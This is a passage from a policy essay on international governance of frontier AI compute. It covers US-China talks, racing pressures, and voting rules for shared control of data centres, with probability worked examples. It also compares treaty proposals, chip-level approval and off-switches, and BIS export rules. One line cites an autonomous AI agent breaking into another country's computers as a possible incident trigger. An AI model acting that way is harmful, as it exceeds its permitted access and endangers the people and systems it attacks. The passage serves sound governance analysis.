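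Publicly supporting pacing commits a company to little, and each company can do so while waiting for the others to go first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that such measures work in the long run. It also says that a company may lose customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing.

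Competition can also improve safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that developers may check each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. They don't know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to hurry. Customers can probably judge more easily whether a model makes mistakes in their accounts than whether it might help someone make a pathogen.

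Concentrating compute in one state has therefore not prevented racing. It might make racing easier to stop, because one legislature or regulator could make all the leading developers slow down together without a treaty. The US government had the power to do this after Amodei's call but did not use it. President Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and said it could not wait until 2027.

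Critics of diversification can reply that a later US government may use its power to regulate the pace of AI development, and that spreading frontier developers across several countries would weaken that power. The objection is fair if American politics stays healthy, and its strength depends on how likely Washington is to regulate the pace before the most dangerous systems exist. If Washington never does, the world bears the political risk of concentration and developers still race.

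### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to incidents in late September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by the end of November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

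Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

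Both sides can reduce some dangers without slowing down. An alert channel might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that one trigger for a warning could be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold.

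The talks have not covered the speed of development. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary as saying of the AI race, "We must stay ahead", and Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The new restrictions on remote access to chips came the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

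Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If he is right, moving compute towards China would not make an agreement easier unless China became confident it could no longer lose. A very large American lead might make China more willing to negotiate, or more willing to take risks.

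In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms' restraint depends on seeing quickly whether a rival has slowed down. Governments can learn of accidents through an incident channel, but neither Beijing nor Washington can use it to find out whether a developer in the other country has stopped training.

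## Sharing control instead of dividing compute

States can spread political risk by sharing control of compute as well as by placing it in different locations. Several states can leave the compute in one body and agree that some uses need approval from more than one of them. Governments that controlled a data centre jointly would not need satellites or an incident channel to check whether a partner had stopped training there, because no partner could start a run without the others.

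### Any, most or all

Suppose three states share control, and each has a 0.1 chance of wanting to abuse the compute, independently of the others. As in the earlier example of five holders, the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if any of them may act alone and 0.1³ = 0.001 if all three must agree. If two must agree, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A partner can also block legitimate use, perhaps to extract a concession or because its government has collapsed. If each partner does this with probability 0.1, the order reverses.

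| Who must agree | Abuse is possible | Legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| A sole holder, for comparison | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the two-of-three rule makes both abuse and obstruction less likely than they are under a sole holder. It also has the lowest expected harm unless one of the two is more than nine times as bad as the other. Unanimity is better if abuse is more than nine times as bad as obstruction, and letting any state act alone is better if obstruction is more than nine times as bad as abuse.

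Unanimity therefore suits decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing model weights, because a few months' delay does much less harm than a permanent mistake. If the partners want to use the compute to design a vaccine during an outbreak, delay is the greater danger, so any one of them should be able to go ahead. Most everyday decisions, such as which customers to serve, fall somewhere in between. Letting any partner halt a training run is the same as requiring everyone's consent to continue it, so the same reasoning covers emergency stops.

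Correlation between the states' risks of abuse weakens the case for unanimity. Suppose each state's risk is still 0.1, but half of that comes from a shock that hits all three at once. The chance of abuse is then about 0.058 under the two-of-three rule and 0.050 under unanimity. If obstruction remains independent, unanimity is worth its delays only when abuse is more than about 32 times as bad as delay. Close allies whose politics tend to change together would therefore gain little by giving every state a veto.

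If it works, shared control avoids much of the conflict between protecting against capture and preventing misuse. Dividing compute among three states gives each one the means to misuse its share, while under a unanimity rule all three would have to agree to the misuse. There is also only one holder to steal from, and the partners have no reason to race one another. But requiring consent does not prevent accidents that nobody foresees. Three governments might well have approved the Castle Bravo nuclear test, because the scientists had underestimated its yield.

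### Who belongs, who votes and where the machines stand

Several researchers have designed institutions based on this idea. The table compares a project for middle powers, a US-led project with a draft treaty, a US-led partnership backed by inspectors and control of chip exports, and chips that need several governments' approval.

| | Middle-power project | Project with a draft treaty | Partnership with inspectors | Approval by chip |
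|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | countries with AI capacity, but not the US or China | nine founders including the US; others may join | the US, allied democracies and companies | any group of governments |
| Voting | no formula; managers run it under state oversight | by equity, with 52% for the US | joint decisions; possible veto on training runs | all or most must sign |
| Hosting | a few core sites in member states | half in the US, half in other founding states | one consolidated project | wherever the chips are |
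| Security | little reliance on foreign-owned compute | split weights and shared kill switches | inspections and common standards | chips stop without a valid licence |
| Exit | no terms | no procedure for leaving | non-compliant states lose chip imports | licences run out |

### A project without the superpowers

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and chips but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They would work together at a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, because researchers and chips achieve more when concentrated. Members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff. In return they would get licences to use the models, either on equal terms or in proportion to what they put in.

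Abecassis and colleagues propose that member states oversee the project and an appointed leadership run it, to avoid the long searches for consensus that slowed some earlier international projects. They give no voting formula or terms for leaving, so no one can calculate how much political risk their design would spread. Managers who can act quickly reduce the risk of obstruction, but they are also a small group that could misuse the project, a risk that counting national votes doesn't measure.

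The blueprint recommends relying as little as possible on compute that is foreign-owned or outside the member states. Renting would be acceptable at first, though a foreign provider might tamper with the models. Funding would also be a problem. The blueprint projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, but warns that its method has significant limitations. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who emigrated long ago, so it is weak evidence of how many would move.

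For the rest of the world, this project would be one more holder of frontier compute. Its members could restrain one another, but they would have no vote on what the United States or China did. Its advantage over separate national programmes is that ten countries would add one new holder instead of up to ten.

### An American majority with foreign checks

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more specific and includes a draft treaty. It bases the project on Intelsat, the consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s, where members' votes depended on their investment. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, which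 would give the project a near-monopoly on AGI.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. If the United States has a 0.1 chance of capture, those decisions are no safer than they would be with a single holder.

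Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the developer, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, but the project's general safety policy would need two-thirds approval.

The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks, because companies' equity carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. The summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. With it, a captured United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree. If each had an independent 0.1 chance of going along with an abuse, the chance that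 at least five would do so would be about 0.0004. The real chance is higher, because many of the founders depend on American military protection.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If any leader could use a switch alone, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of using it wrongly, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

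The founders would each hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, using a technique such as Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. One point is useless alone because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two reveal the line and therefore the secret. With a more complicated curve, the scheme could require any six of nine holders. This protects a stored copy, but to run the model, someone has to put the weights back together, and the people who operate the machines running it may then be able to copy them.

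The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country that trained large models without permission would lose its good standing and be shut out of AI trade. The draft does not explain how a member could leave.

Forethought thinks the United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, especially since it would still control most of what happened. That control makes the plan easier for Washington to accept but a weaker hedge. The author tentatively favors the project but has become more hesitant since first writing about it, and worries that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, and the author concedes that most of humanity would be underrepresented.

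### Inspectors and a treaty on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts more weight on enforcement. He proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set safety standards and check whether companies and data centres follow them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips but could regain it by complying again.

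Enforcement would be easier because few companies make advanced chips. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and says the case for his scheme would be much weaker if they didn't.

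A US-led partnership of governments and companies would then do the frontier training. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partners. Partners that pay more receive more of the technology and get their aircraft earlier. An ally in such a programme has a financial stake and some influence, but not necessarily a veto. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

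Belfield ranks the allied partnership above private and purely national projects for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and they depend on how the allies would share decisions. If the United States could overrule everyone, the partnership would resist misuse by Washington no better than a national project.

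He thinks the agency would probably have to start without China. Getting inspectors into data centres might also take many years. The IAEA had no model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding, and the Soviet Union had long objected to inspections on its territory.

### Consent built into the chips

Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after all parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The hardware would then enforce each party's treaty right to block a run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates how close 20 such mechanisms are to working and gives this one his lowest rating.

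| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | deployable now |
| Checks of cloud companies' usage records | deployable now |
| Locating a chip by how fast it answers a signal | near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | needs research and development |
| Off-switches inside the chip | needs research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | speculative |

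The off-switch design suggests how approval could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. A signed licence tops up the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. If several governments had to sign each licence, each would have a veto.

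No prototype of joint approval exists. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, how to choose the governments that sign, or what should happen if one of them doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, a political crisis in one country could stop everyone's work, but if it counts as consent, an attacker could obtain a country's approval by cutting its connection.

Ansari cites an estimate that technology for counting operations on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the technology would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. The chips already installed are a lesser obstacle, because if the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they will make up less than 3 per cent of it in four years. A bigger worry is that chip manufacturing might become less concentrated over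 the same period, which would make it easier to buy chips without the controls. Developers are also learning to train models across scattered sites, so approval rules for large clusters might miss some runs.

### An American limit on foreign compute

The United States once wrote a rule for dividing compute between countries in explicit percentages. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents it as a way to protect national security while letting trusted buyers abroad use American chips. The official text, as published by BIS, set three limits for companies with "universal validated end user" status, an approval to build data centres across many countries:

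- An American company could place no more than 50 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States.
- A company from the United States or another close ally could place no more than 25 per cent outside that group of countries.
- It could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the group.

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists 19 places in the group, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan. Approved companies could not train the most advanced closed models outside the group without permission, though they could run finished models there. Most other countries also had a quota on chip imports. The law firm Perkins Coie puts it at roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country over a set period, about a thirtieth of what Colossus 2 has now.

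BIS required an American company to keep at least half of its compute at home and allowed it to keep all of it there, whereas an investor who wants to diversify usually caps the largest holding. The 7 per cent limit did spread the remainder, so that no host outside the close allies could gain much leverage over a company.

Suppose a company used the limits to the full, with half of its compute at home, a quarter in one close ally, and 7, 7, 7 and 4 per cent in four other countries. By the portfolio formula, that would equal about 3.0 uncorrelated bets, compared with about 1.7 for the world's compute, based on the 2025 cluster figures. But this spread would protect against trouble in the host countries much better than against trouble in Washington, because the same American company would own every site.

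The limits never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officers not to enforce the framework and said it would issue a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The percentages were still in the federal code in August 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 under a new rule that also removed the controls on exporting model weights.

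American law no longer limits what share of its compute a company may put abroad. The new rule depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo will get access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance at a data centre anywhere in the world. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

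The rule can also cover chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts serving restricted customers on that scale. The US government can therefore legally block some uses of compute in other countries, whose governments have no similar power over US data centres.

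### When the host seizes the machines

The main objection to all these designs is that the host can break the agreement. It has police and soldiers near the building, and its partners have only a document. Suppose that three states have agreed on unanimity, and that a host which wants to abuse the compute can seize and use it with probability s. The chance of abuse is then

0.001 + 0.099s

If seizure always works, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a sole holder. If it works more than about 27 per cent of the time, the unanimity rule gives less protection than a two-of-three rule that nobody can break. BIS required approved companies to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", though a company can do little to stop an army from taking them.

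Defenders of shared control can reply that no single host should have all the machines. If three partners each host a third, a captured host gets a third at most. The chance that at least one of them attempts a seizure rises to 0.271, but the expected share that captured hosts get stays the same. If the agreement breaks down, split hosting leaves the compute divided, with the benefits and dangers of division. Under Forethought's plan, a captured United States would seize half of the project's compute, which is better than the 72 per cent of AI compute now on its territory. But the other half would be spread across up to eight countries, and if the project had hired an American developer, most of the people who knew how to train its models might be in the United States.

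Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, so dependence on foreign supplies can also deter a host. The threat of losing new chips and model updates would be a strong deterrent for the UAE. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, G42's permission to import advanced chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. An expiring permit works much like the licence in an off-switch design, except that it stops new chips and leaves the old ones running.

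Threatening the United States in this way would be harder. It depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but it designs the chips and is trying to make more of them at home. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on it for protection against China. If the United States threatened to withdraw that protection, Belfield doubts that these allies would defend themselves or that Britain and France would defend them. The partners best placed to punish an American seizure might therefore be afraid to try.

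The remaining reply is verification, which works best against secret cheating. Ansari argues that controls on chips can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals and cameras. That standard is sensible for a government that wants to keep its chip supply and its reputation, but it is much less useful against a faction that has decided to seize the machines openly. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Its break with the inspectors was public, but that warning did not stop the test. Partners in a shared AI project would need a way to act on a warning, such as switches that disable the chips or enough compute of their own to keep going.
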